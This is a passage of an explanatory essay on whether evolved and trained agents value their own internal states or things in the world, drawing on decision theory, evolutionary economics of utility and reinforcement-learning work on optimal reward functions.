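# Do evolved and trained agents value their own internal states or things in the world?

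## Utility functions, fitness and the question

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices maximise the expected value of those numbers. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, where the agent is usually a person choosing between goods or gambles. Economists who work on evolution extend it to animals by modelling natural selection as a designer that gives creatures utility functions. Robson and Samuelson (2011) say in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that they do not think evolution literally solves a design problem. Engineers do something comparable when they train an artificial agent, altering a network until its behaviour scores well by some measure. In both cases, the question is whether the resulting utility function ranks the agent's own states, such as sensations, reward signals or the contents of memory, or things in the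 world, including things the agent will never perceive.

For most of the nineteenth century, economists largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and one option had more utility than another if it yielded more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the change in meaning to Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto, who attacked this usage around 1900. Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Economists then made preference the basic notion and defined utility in terms of it. The modern term therefore leaves open whether people value their own pleasure or things in the world.

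### Preference, utility and domain

An agent has a preference when it evaluates one item as better than another. For example, a forager that likes sweet food might prefer honey to berries, and berries to an empty basket. If it can compare every pair of outcomes (completeness), and if whenever it likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, it also likes A at least as well as C (transitivity), then some set of numbers represents its ordering. Any numbers in the right order will do. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the basket, the berries and the honey work as well as 0, 1 and 100, so the numbers do not measure how much better honey is, and they cannot settle a choice that involves risk.

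Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to fill this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the method. We assign the empty basket a utility of 0 and honey a utility of 1, then offer the forager a choice between berries for certain and a walk to a tree that may hold honey or nothing. To find the expected utility of the walk, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If the forager is indifferent when the chance of honey is 3/4, berries have a utility of 3/4, because the walk's expected utility is (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4. The forager will therefore stay with the berries if the chance of honey is 60 per cent, which gives the walk an expected utility of 0.6, but will walk if the chance is 80 per cent.

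The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every number by four and adding one gives the basket, the berries and the honey scores of 1, 4 and 5, and the forager still makes exactly the same choices. A utility of 4 therefore doesn't measure an amount of pleasure or of anything else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to the agent as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two options, at the same probability, doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

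The domain of a utility function is the set of things it ranks. The example describes the outcomes as baskets of food, but that description doesn't settle what the domain is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences raises the same difficulty. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. They rank the results, and the goods are a means to them. Similarly, a forager who prefers honey may be ranking the honey itself or something it leads to.

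The mathematics of utility functions does not settle whether agents value their own internal states or things in the world. In the blog post *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, Peter de Blanc (2009) points out that an agent can base its utilities on any property of the futures it considers, such as the number of people holding ice cream cones, and its preferences will still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. An internal-state utility function is a special case that gives equal numbers to any two futures in which the agent's own states are the same, however much the rest of the world differs. De Blanc calls such a function "perception-determined" when it depends only on signals that the mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is an example, but the number of living humans is not. A world-state utility function can give different numbers to two futures even if the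 agent's own states are the same in both. The utility function in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) has a very broad domain of this kind, since it assigns a number to a whole history of states of the world.

### Fitness, proxies and reward signals

Fitness is expected reproductive success, the quantity on which natural selection acts. It has to be expected rather than actual success, because otherwise "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition, comparable to fragility. A fit animal may die childless, just as a fragile glass may never break.

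A simple average of offspring is not quite the right measure either. The entry uses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one organism has two offspring every year and another has one in odd years and three in even years, so both average two. If each generation lasts a year, the steady line multiplies by four every two years and the variable line only by three. After ten generations, a single founder has 1,024 descendants in the steady line and 243 in the variable one. (The entry prints 512 for the steady line, which is the count after nine generations.) This refinement matters little for the forager's choice of food, so expected offspring will do.

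A proxy is something that was correlated with success in the environment where an agent evolved or was trained. Sweetness, for example, is a proxy for nourishment. *The Human Sweet Tooth*, a review of the biology, explains that sugar has calories and sweet things are rarely poisonous.

A reward signal is a quantity in a brain or a training process that changes future behaviour according to how well things went. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, compares the rewards that engineers specify with the "primary rewards" that evolution hard-wired into animals because they affected reproduction. In animals, the best-known candidate for the signal is the activity of dopamine-releasing neurons, which fire in a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. Dopamine's exact role remains controversial. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations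 of Economic Behavior*, contrast Wolfram Schultz, who stresses its part in learning, with Kent Berridge, who connects it with wanting. Psychologists also use "reward" for things that set off the signal, such as juice or honey, but in animals the signal itself is an event in the brain.

Selection and learning both fit behaviour to circumstances, but selection works on populations, while learning happens within a life. Foragers inherit slightly different likings, and those whose likings lead to more offspring pass them on more often, so the common likings shift over many generations without any single forager changing. A forager learns by trying a tree, then going back or staying away depending on whether the signal rises. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution supplied the hunger drive, and the blogger worked out alone that opening the fridge and eating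 a slice of Swiss cheese would satisfy it.

Both processes shape the liking for sweetness. Newborns have had no time to learn that sugar is nourishing, but *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that they respond to sweet tastes with positive facial expressions and sucking. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* separates this innate preference, which peaks in childhood and adolescence, from a learned one that depends on how much sweet food a person is used to. Selection has had far too little time to adapt the innate preference to the modern diet. In an example from the LessWrong forum's entry on *adaptation executors*, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients do not start to find lettuce delicious.

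Another difference is that selection responds to outcomes in the world, whereas learning depends on a reward signal inside the animal, which responds only to what reaches its nervous system. Whether a forager's grandchildren survive affects which likings spread, but a forager that dies before they are born cannot learn from the outcome. An agent need not pursue the quantity that shaped it, so we cannot safely infer its goals directly from either process.

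### What the forager might want

When the forager reaches for honey, its utility function could be defined over at least five things. For each version of the function, the last column of the table gives two outcomes that it would score equally if they differed in no other way.

| What the function ranks | Internal state? | Two outcomes with equal utility |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring | No | Two children raised on honey; two raised on tubers |
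| Nourishment | No | A meal of honey; an equally nourishing meal of meat |
| Sugar eaten | No | Honey on the tongue; the same sugar in a tasteless capsule |
| The taste of sweetness | Yes | Honey; a calorie-free sweetener with the same taste |
| A neural reward signal | Yes | Honey; an electrode that produces the same signal |

Nourishment counts as external here, even though it is a condition of the forager's own body. "Internal" refers to the states of the system that perceives, remembers and chooses, and a body can be short of a nutrient without that system registering it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) gives the example of bread, which tastes fine even though it lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts once supplied reliably.

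Where human ancestors lived, all five would have led to nearly the same choices, because nobody had a calorie-free sweetener or an electrode to stimulate the brain. Natural sweetness came mostly from honey and fruit, so a forager who sought the taste also got sugar and its energy. According to an article in the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, a quick taste let foragers judge the calories in a plant before they put effort into gathering it, and individuals who were better at getting calories had more surviving children.

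The agreement was close only for choices among sweet and less sweet foods. *Oral health in transition* estimates that the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania some of whom still live largely by foraging, get roughly 11–15 per cent of their calories from honey and bee larvae and 32–35 per cent from game. The Hadza are a modern people, so their diet is only a rough guide to ancestral ones, but a forager that ranked foods only by sweetness would have left much good food uneaten. Its liking for sweetness must be one part of a larger utility function, and the five candidates are different interpretations of that part.

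Because the readings agreed so well, selection could hardly favor one over the other. Two foragers that make the same choices have the same expected number of offspring, whatever each one values, unless one utility function takes more resources to build or run. Watching the forager in its old surroundings wouldn't help much to tell the readings apart either.

In new surroundings, the things an animal might value, such as sweet taste and sugar, do not always occur together. Non-nutritive sweeteners provide the taste without the energy, and *Determinants of Sweetness Preference* notes a growing debate about their effect on what people like. Ethylene glycol, the chemical in antifreeze, is sweet and poisonous, and it accounts for a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. A dog's drinking antifreeze does not establish that it values the taste, because a dog that values sugar and believes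 antifreeze contains some would drink it too. Choices depend on beliefs as well as values, so a mistake about the world can look exactly like indifference to it. Telling the two apart requires observing what an agent chooses when it knows the sweet thing contains no sugar.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that the forager's utility is "over internal states" can mean any of three things, and people arguing about it often switch from one meaning to another.

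The claim may be that the forager computes the value of a plan from information inside its own head. This is true of every agent, whatever it values. A forager deciding whether to walk to a tree beyond the hill can't see the tree, so it must rely on its memory of the tree, some sense of the season and perhaps an estimate that the chance of finding fruit is 60 per cent. A forager that cared only about its children would also have to use this information in its head.

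The claim may instead be that the forager aims to bring about a future state of itself. De Blanc describes how such an agent would evaluate a plan. It would imagine the futures that could follow, work out the pleasure minus pain it would experience in each, and average the results, weighted by probability. A forager with an external aim can follow the same procedure with the same probabilities. It also imagines the tree with honey and the tree without, but it might evaluate each future by the number of children who have eaten, even on evenings it may not live to see. Although both calculations take place in the forager's head, only the first measures the forager's own experience. The main dispute is over whether an agent can really have an external aim, and whether evolved and trained agents do.

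The remaining claim is that some function of internal states describes the forager's behaviour, whatever the forager actually values. A commenter on de Blanc's post offered a general way to construct such a function. An agent knows the world only through its senses, so it must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a world-state utility function. Combining the reconstruction and the evaluation into a single step gives a function of perceptions. For a forager that cares about its children's meals, this function takes in sights and sounds, infers meals from them and scores the meals.

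The dispute here is over how much we learn about an agent by describing it as maximising a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory records a long-standing worry that, with enough freedom in how one describes the outcomes, any pattern of choice can count as utility maximisation. A good fit also doesn't show that the agent contains anything corresponding to the function. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as a statement of the problem its designer must solve, and they do not require the agent to represent it. Robson and Robalino distinguish utility as an analyst's device for describing behaviour from utility as measurable brain activity that drives choice. If utility is brain activity, then which domain is the forager's own is an empirical question. If it is only an analyst's device, two functions that fit every possible choice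 equally well are equally good, and there may be no further fact about which domain is the forager's own.

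## Why natural selection would reward food and not only offspring

The five things a forager might want lead to nearly the same choices only if the forager knows how they are connected. A forager that valued only offspring would eat honey if it knew that honey leads to surviving children, but it has no easy way to learn this. Economists have used this gap to explain why natural selection would produce creatures that want food, warmth and sex for their own sake. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) cites the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods.

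### Selection as principal, forager as agent

The usual model comes from the economics of the firm. An owner (the principal) wants profit but knows much less than the manager (the agent) about how the business runs day to day, so the owner writes a contract that gives the manager a reason to pursue profit. In the evolutionary version, which Robson and Robalino credit to the economist Kenneth Binmore, natural selection is the owner and the individual is the manager. The individual knows where the fruit is this week, but the long-run effects of eating fruit show up only over many generations, as ancestors who liked it left more descendants. A utility function lets the individual use both kinds of information in a single choice, because it inherits the value of each outcome and estimates the probabilities itself. Unlike an employer, selection also shapes what the agent wants in the first place.

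Rayo and Robson offer the model as a metaphor for how inherited likings spread gradually, without a designer. The "best" utility function is the one whose bearers would multiply faster than the bearers of any other, provided that mutation produces it. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) set up their model so that selection can reach the best function in small steps, each of which makes the agent like steak a little more or a little less.

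Selection can adjust a liking for carrots in this way however complicated the connection between eating carrots and having children. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require far more trial and error than this, and that a summary of even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would run to thousands of pages.

Robson and Robalino illustrate the division of labour with a model of diet. A forager divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each one. Its rate of producing offspring depends on how much of each food it gets. If the chances of finding food in each place stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix the forager's whole timetable, and it would need no utility function. In practice the chances change too quickly, but the forager can observe them. It will do as well as possible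 if it inherits the formula relating food intake to offspring and uses it as its utility function.

Suppose the rate at which a forager produces offspring is proportional to the square root of its honey supply plus the square root of its meat supply, so that each extra portion of either food adds less than the one before. If full-time searching would bring in honey at a rate of 0.6 and meat at a rate of 0.3, the forager does best by spending two-thirds of its time on honey. In a dry year, when the rate for honey falls to 0.15, it does best by spending one-third. The same formula gives the best split in both years, whereas a forager with a fixed timetable inherited from wetter times would have about 6 per cent fewer offspring in the dry year.

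### Too few children to learn from

The forager in this model cares about food. Robson and Robalino argue that if it cared only about children, and judged foods by how many children it had, it would have too few children to learn from, since each couple in a stable population has an average of two.

In their example, a forager chooses between two options. Option A produces one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B produces one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. A is better, with an average of 5/3 children against 4/3. A forager that cares only about children and doesn't know the odds tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two options tie with probability 4/9, and in half of those cases the coin picks A. The forager therefore commits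 to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and makes the wrong choice a third of the time.

A forager born liking A never makes this mistake. It has 5/3 children on average (about 1.67), while the experimenter's average after committing is (2/3 × 5/3) + (1/3 × 4/3) = 14/9 (about 1.56). Compounded over ten generations, this difference would make the line with the inborn liking about twice as large. More experience helps only slowly. If the experimenter tried each option twice, it would still choose wrongly 26 per cent of the time, and its four trials would already have produced at least four children.

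The example leaves out learning from other people. If a band of foragers pooled the results of 25 trials of each option, it would choose wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time. But someone would have to keep track of what fifty parents ate and how many children they had, and the true effect of a food is rarely as large as the difference between A and B. The inborn liking also has a weakness, because it helps only while A remains the better option.

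### Robson's bandit

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, proves a more general result about a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different, unknown odds. Each pull gives a forager some rate of food consumption, and each rate of consumption leads to some rate of offspring. The forager gets many pulls and must find the arm that leads to more offspring.

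A forager with the right utility function can solve this without any beliefs about probabilities. It alternates between the two arms and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. When the difference passes a set threshold, it settles on the arm that has yielded more. Because it gets a utility from every meal, it can gather far more evidence than it could by counting offspring.

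The utility function has to match how food affects the number of offspring, though. Suppose again that offspring are proportional to the square root of food. One arm always gives 4 units of food, and the other gives 9 units or nothing with equal probability. The second arm gives more food on average, 4.5 units against 4, but the first leads to more offspring, because the square root of 4 is 2 and the average of 3 and 0 is 1.5. A forager that maximized its total food would settle on the second arm and have fewer offspring on average.

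Robson also proves the converse. This same utility function is implicit in the choices produced by any rule that gives the best result for all possible odds. Economists call this a revealed-preference claim because it concerns only what the forager chooses.

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001), a survey from the same year, compares the liking for food with the scoring system of the chess program Deep Blue. The program can look only a few moves ahead, so it usually can't work out who will win. Instead, it adds up scores for the remaining pieces and for features of the position. Those scores could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games. The score for a queen would then summarize how much having one contributed to winning those games, just as a liking for honey summarizes how honey affected the lives of ancestors.

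Robson thinks of utility as pleasure, which would make the forager's utility function about its own internal state. The proof doesn't depend on this, because the rule only requires a number that rises with food in the right proportion. That number could measure the food the forager has eaten or the pleasure the food gave it.

### Which goods enter the utility function

Rayo and Robson ask what a utility function should include when some of the evidence comes from an individual's ancestry and some from the individual's own observations. In their model, fitness depends on an action and on a state of the world that nobody observes directly. One clue to that state, *s*, is a fact that has stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as fatty food being a vital source of energy. The other, *t*, is local information, such as the position and strength of a hunter's prey. The individual observes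 *t* but doesn't know *s*. Selection has had time to fit the utility function to *s*, but it can't build in a separate response to every possible *t*.

If individuals were born knowing *s*, a utility function that counted only offspring would work perfectly. If utility could depend on every detail of *t*, selection could attach a reward to the right action in each situation, and the individual would not need to draw inferences. Neither case fits people very well. Nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects the health of their children, but mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good.

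For the realistic case, in which the individual is ignorant of *s* and utility can't vary with *t*, Rayo and Robson prove that a function of the following form leads to the best choice for every *t*, given some conditions on how actions affect fitness:

utility = offspring + a term that depends on the action and on *s*

They also show that valuing offspring alone is almost never optimal. Suppose a forager is deciding how much honey to eat, and its fitness falls with the square of the difference between the amount it eats and the right amount. Ancestral experience points to 10 units, and the forager's own observations point to 14. If the two clues are equally precise, the best estimate is 12. A forager that maximised offspring using only its own evidence would eat 14. If its utility also falls with the square of the difference between the amount it eats and 10, it will eat 12 without knowing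 why 10 matters. If the ancestral clue is three times as precise as its own, the best estimate is 11, and the forager will eat that amount if the extra term has three times the weight.

Goods therefore get the most weight when ancestral experience of them is most reliable compared with the individual's own. Rayo and Robson suggest that this explains an anecdote about hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though the many river crossings are more dangerous overall. There is seldom a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, but a river is often worth crossing, and the hiker's own judgement of it is a better guide than ancestral experience. Rayo and Robson also cite experiments in which monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes quickly learned to fear them by watching a frightened monkey, but learned to fear flowers much less readily.

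Offspring depend on the action, so the same utility function can be written in terms of actions and states of the world, with no separate term for offspring. The formula therefore shouldn't be read as a list of two separate things that people want. The result rules out a creature that values only offspring, but it leaves open what else the creature values. The extra term in the formula is a score for actions such as eating. In their immune system example, Rayo and Robson treat a smell, which is a sensation, as something that enters utility. Valuing either the action or the sensation could guide the individual to the right choice.

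### Agents that misread the evidence

Samuelson and Swinkels model an agent with a different weakness. It receives evidence about everything that matters but interprets some of it badly. The agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Each choice leads to success (surviving long enough to reproduce) with some probability, and the agent receives a noisy signal of each probability. It has to use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, although some signals deserve more trust than others. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has an additional utility of *y*, which may be zero. The agent eats if *y* plus its estimate of how much eating would change its probability of success is greater than zero.

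If the agent interprets its signals correctly, the best value of *y* is zero, and it should care only about success. Otherwise, selection favours the value of *y* that makes the agent indifferent exactly when eating and not eating are equally good given the evidence.

In one example, the chance of success from eating is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The chance of success from not eating is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the agent takes at face value. When its two estimates are equal, the chance from eating is 1/2 on average, so eating is better by 1/6 even though the agent sees no difference. The best correction is *y* = 1/3, which raises the overall success rate from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew the true figure of 1/3 would succeed about 55.6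 per cent of the time, so a taste for food only partly makes up for not knowing it.

The strength of the taste for food depends on the agent's mistakes rather than on how valuable food is. Even something vital to reproduction, such as courtship, needs no utility of its own if the agent likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it. Mistakes matter only when the agent is nearly indifferent, because a slightly stronger liking changes no other choice. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an extreme case. People can put it off for only a few seconds, and hardly anyone ever has reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

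By the same reasoning, selection can even make an agent value things that have no direct effect on fitness. A hunter may have good evidence about the dangers of today's hunt but poor evidence about whether it can afford to skip a meal, since famine can follow years of plenty. A strong liking for steak will send it on hunts that are too dangerous, while a moderate liking will sometimes let it turn down a steak that is already in front of it. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can improve on both by giving the hunter a moderate liking for steak and making it uncomfortable near a steak it isn't eating. The hunter will then eat the steak in front of it, but it can stay home on a dangerous day without discomfort because there is no steak in sight.

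They think this works only when the steak stimulates the senses reliably enough for selection to attach a utility to the stimulus, as a sizzling steak does but one in the grocer's freezer doesn't. Perception therefore limits what selection can reward, but the hunter's discomfort might still be about the steak rather than its smell.

### Special-purpose mechanisms

These models all assume a creature that has a utility function and reasons flexibly about how to get what it ranks highly. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson hasn't shown that such creatures evolved. Robson compares them with automata whose genes dictate every choice, but gives no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with such automata.

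Vromen suggests another possibility, drawn from evolutionary psychology and Gerd Gigerenzer's research on simple rules of thumb. A creature might have many specialised mechanisms for tasks such as finding food, choosing mates or avoiding predators, each operating only under certain conditions. Its behaviour would be flexible because different circumstances would trigger different mechanisms, but it could not compare all its options on one scale. Robson also treats desires as fixed inputs to a decision, whereas in these mechanisms desires and beliefs change together, and one mechanism may produce a desire that another acts on.

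Evolutionary psychologists argue that specialised mechanisms are faster than general reasoning and make fewer mistakes on recurring problems. They cite experiments in which people struggle to apply a simple rule of logic but do considerably better when the task is to catch someone cheating on a social contract. General reasoning has the advantage in new circumstances, which are the main focus of Robson's argument. Vromen recognises that the disagreement is partly empirical, since the two sides differ over which problems did most to shape the human mind.

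Vromen also disputes Robson's claim that utilities are an efficient way to store preferences. Robson reasons that 100 foods need only 100 utilities, whereas a separate instruction for each pair of foods would require 4,950 instructions. Vromen replies that innate behaviour need not work pair by pair, and that Robson ignores the effort of comparing utilities for every choice.

Another objection is that Robson's bandit rule requires too much memory. Vromen thinks it more plausible that early ancestors stayed with an arm when the last result satisfied them and switched when it didn't, which could leave them switching forever. The evidence from animals favours Robson here. Robson's survey describes a 1978 experiment in which John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits, a species of small songbird, a choice between two feeding options with unknown odds. The birds gave up some food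 in the short run to learn about the options and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum, though they may not have used Robson's rule.

Vromen's objection is a good reason to doubt that people and animals have a single, general utility function, but it is weaker against the explanation of why they want food. A specialised feeding mechanism also has to respond to something the animal can detect in time to act on it, which rules out the number of its surviving grandchildren.

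### Letting a search choose the reward

Computer scientists have studied the same problem by letting a program search for goals or reward functions. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes an early simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Creatures moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each creature had two neural networks. One, which the creature inherited and kept unchanged for life, evaluated how good its current situation was. The other chose its actions and changed whenever the evaluation rose or fell. Ackley and Littman didn't specify a measure of fitness. Creatures that ate enough could reproduce, and those that starved or met a predator died.

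Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved did much worse, so most of the benefit in this comparison came from learning, and evolving the goals added relatively little. The genes are better evidence of what the inherited goals were for. Early in a run, the genes for evaluating nearby food as good varied little across the population, while the genes for the creatures' initial behaviour varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman concluded that creatures at first needed to value food in order to learn to approach it, and that this mattered less once they inherited the tendency to approach it. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, also simulated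 populations with inborn systems for evaluating actions, and argued that such a system must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the reward from the designer's measure of success more cleanly. It defines the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. The designer chooses the measure of fitness, but the agent has no access to it and learns only from its reward.

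In their main example, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four areas. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their positions vary between lifetimes. The agent gains one point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and it becomes hungry again one step after eating. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and adjusts those estimates with experience.

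Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was quite different from the measure of fitness.

| Condition of the agent | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
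| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is usually hungry, and when it is, this reward function includes a penalty of 0.04 for also being thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on hunger alone had a thirst penalty, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Larger rewards for avoiding thirst produced agents that were seldom thirsty but gained less fitness. The worst of the natural candidates gave zero reward for being hungry and a positive reward for not being hungry. Singh and colleagues think it did badly because, without any negative rewards, the agent had too little reason to explore. Rewards that could use any two numbers for hungry and not hungry are a fairer comparison, and these also did worse than the best reward with a thirst penalty.

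The penalty helps because the agent has a limited lifetime to learn. Given unlimited time, Q-learning finds the best way to collect whatever reward it receives, so an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually discover that it must drink first. A penalty for thirst spares it much of this search. The agent needs water in every environment, so the same penalty is always useful, but the water's location varies and the agent has to learn it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen rewards can make up for an agent's limitations, which is another reason for rewards to differ from the designer's goals.

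The approach also accounts for behaviour that has little obvious connection to food or safety. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself, and that eating and exploring differ only in how directly they contribute to reproductive success. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and proposes that an agent could create new goals during its life, using a higher-order objective defined by its own features. The paper's main example is expected prediction error, which concerns the agent's own predictions,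 even if the resulting goals are about the world.

As with the forager in its old surroundings, the grid agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it values its own states or the things that cause them. The agent always registers its hunger and thirst correctly, so it would behave the same way whether it wanted to have enough water or wanted its thirst indicator to read zero.

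## A model of an agent that learns what pays without knowing why

The grid agent's reward function stayed the same throughout its life. If an agent's utility function changes during its life, the value that guides a choice (decision utility) can differ from the value the agent feels when the outcome arrives (experienced utility). In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) finds this distinction in a 1997 paper by Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, who revived Jeremy Bentham's account of pleasure and pain. Bentham himself saw no such difference and took people's choices as a direct measure of their pleasure. Robson and Samuelson built a model to explain why selection might produce both kinds of utility. In that model, an agent that aims at its own future feelings can choose badly if it forecasts them correctly.

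### Two choices and one measure of success

The agent makes one choice in each of two periods. Suppose a forager first chooses where to camp, x1, and a season later chooses how to divide its time between hunting and gathering, x2. Its fitness in each season is:

z1 = f1(x1) + s1

z2 = γz1 + f2(x1, x2) + s2

The function f1 gives the average result of each camp, and s1 is luck, such as the weather. In the second season, γz1 is the part of the first season's success that carries over, since a well-fed forager starts the new season in better health. The function f2 depends on both choices, because how well a division of time works may depend on the camp. Total fitness, z, is z1 + z2. The forager chooses its camp before it knows s1. It then sees how the first season went and chooses x2 before it knows s2.

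Suppose γ is 0.5, the best camp has an f1 of 2, and the best use of time there has an f2 of 3. With average luck, the forager gets 2 in the first season and 1 + 3 = 4 in the second, for a total of 6. Each unit of first-season fitness adds 1.5 to the total, because half of it carries over into the second season.

As in the model of diet, circumstances change too quickly for selection to build in the right choices. Selection can attach utility to total fitness, but not to x1 or x2 themselves. For example, people haven't had time to evolve a liking for drive-through breakfast queues, but they can evolve to find relief from hunger rewarding.

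The forager therefore has to work out which choices raise z. Robson and Samuelson note in a footnote that it need not know f1 and f2 at the start. It can learn which choices lead to high utility, and it will come to act "as if" it "knows" the functions. A forager that has tried three camps and remembers how each turned out can return to the best one without knowing that a nearby salt lick attracts the game.

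### Why the utility function becomes a step

If utility could take any value and the forager noticed every difference, selection could simply set utility equal to z. Robson and Samuelson add two constraints, which Robson had discussed in 2001 and which Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, turned into a formal model. (The final version of their paper came out in 2007.)

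One constraint is that utility has a maximum and a minimum, because it depends on physical processes in the brain. Robson and Samuelson cite research on electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, in which the neurons' response rises with the stimulation at first but then levels off. They put utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The other constraint is that the agent misses small differences in expected utility, so it picks at random among the options within some small distance of the best one.

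Neither constraint would matter much alone. An agent that noticed every difference, however small, could use a compressed scale. If its utility had no limit, the scale could be steep enough to make small differences in fitness feel large. When both constraints apply, the agent can't be highly sensitive everywhere on the scale, so selection determines where it is most sensitive.

Suppose a forager's best plan brings in 10 baskets of fruit on average and a slightly worse plan brings in 9.8, both with normally distributed luck that has a standard deviation of 1 basket. If utility rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 baskets, their expected utilities are 0.50 and 0.49. If utility is instead 0 below 10 baskets and 1 from 10 up, a plan's expected utility is its chance of bringing in at least 10 baskets, which is 0.50 for the best plan and 0.42 for the other. The difference is about eight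 times as large. A forager that doesn't notice differences in expected utility smaller than 0.02 might settle for a plan that averages 0.4 baskets less than the best on the even scale, but only about 0.05 baskets less with the step.

A step does at least as well as any other shape. The expected utilities of two plans are furthest apart when every harvest that is more likely under the better plan gets the maximum utility and every harvest that is more likely under the worse plan gets the minimum. The bell curves for the two plans have the same shape and cross at 9.9 baskets, so the utility function should jump from 0 to 1 there. As the forager's perception improves, the plans it confuses with the best plan are closer to the best, and the step moves towards 10, the average harvest under the best plan. Rayo and Becker compare this function to a bonus that a firm pays only when a worker's output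 reaches a target.

The forager's expected utility still changes smoothly from plan to plan, and only the outcomes have extreme values, so people need not be either blissful or miserable. Robson and Samuelson also get functions with more steps by assuming that the agent knows something about current conditions that selection can't build in, such as whether the last harvest was good or bad. Each condition then has its own step, and more common conditions have higher steps. In the version they solve explicitly, a step's height is proportional to the square root of the condition's probability. If bad harvests are four times as common as good ones, the step for bad harvests is twice as high.

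*Why known unknowns may be better than knowns*, a note from the University of Gothenburg, challenges the assumption that an agent must choose at random among options it can't tell apart. Suppose a forager can tell that C is better than A but can't distinguish B from either. If it misses only differences below a fixed size, B must be better than A, because C is noticeably better than A but not noticeably better than B. According to the note, agents that reason like this can find the best option almost regardless of how coarse their feelings are, and selection would then favour a different utility function from Rayo and Becker's. However, the agent needs considerable powers of inference and has to compare many pairs of options before it can use them.

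### Why the step moves

A step helps only if it is in the right place. Suppose fruit becomes so abundant that the best plan brings in 13 baskets on average and a slightly worse one brings in 12.8. If the step stays at 10, the expected utilities are 0.9987 and 0.9974, and a forager that misses differences below 0.02 might accept almost a basket less than it could get. Moving the step to 13 makes the forager as careful as before. Rayo and Becker compare this to the pupil, which opens in the dark so that the eye can still tell shades apart.

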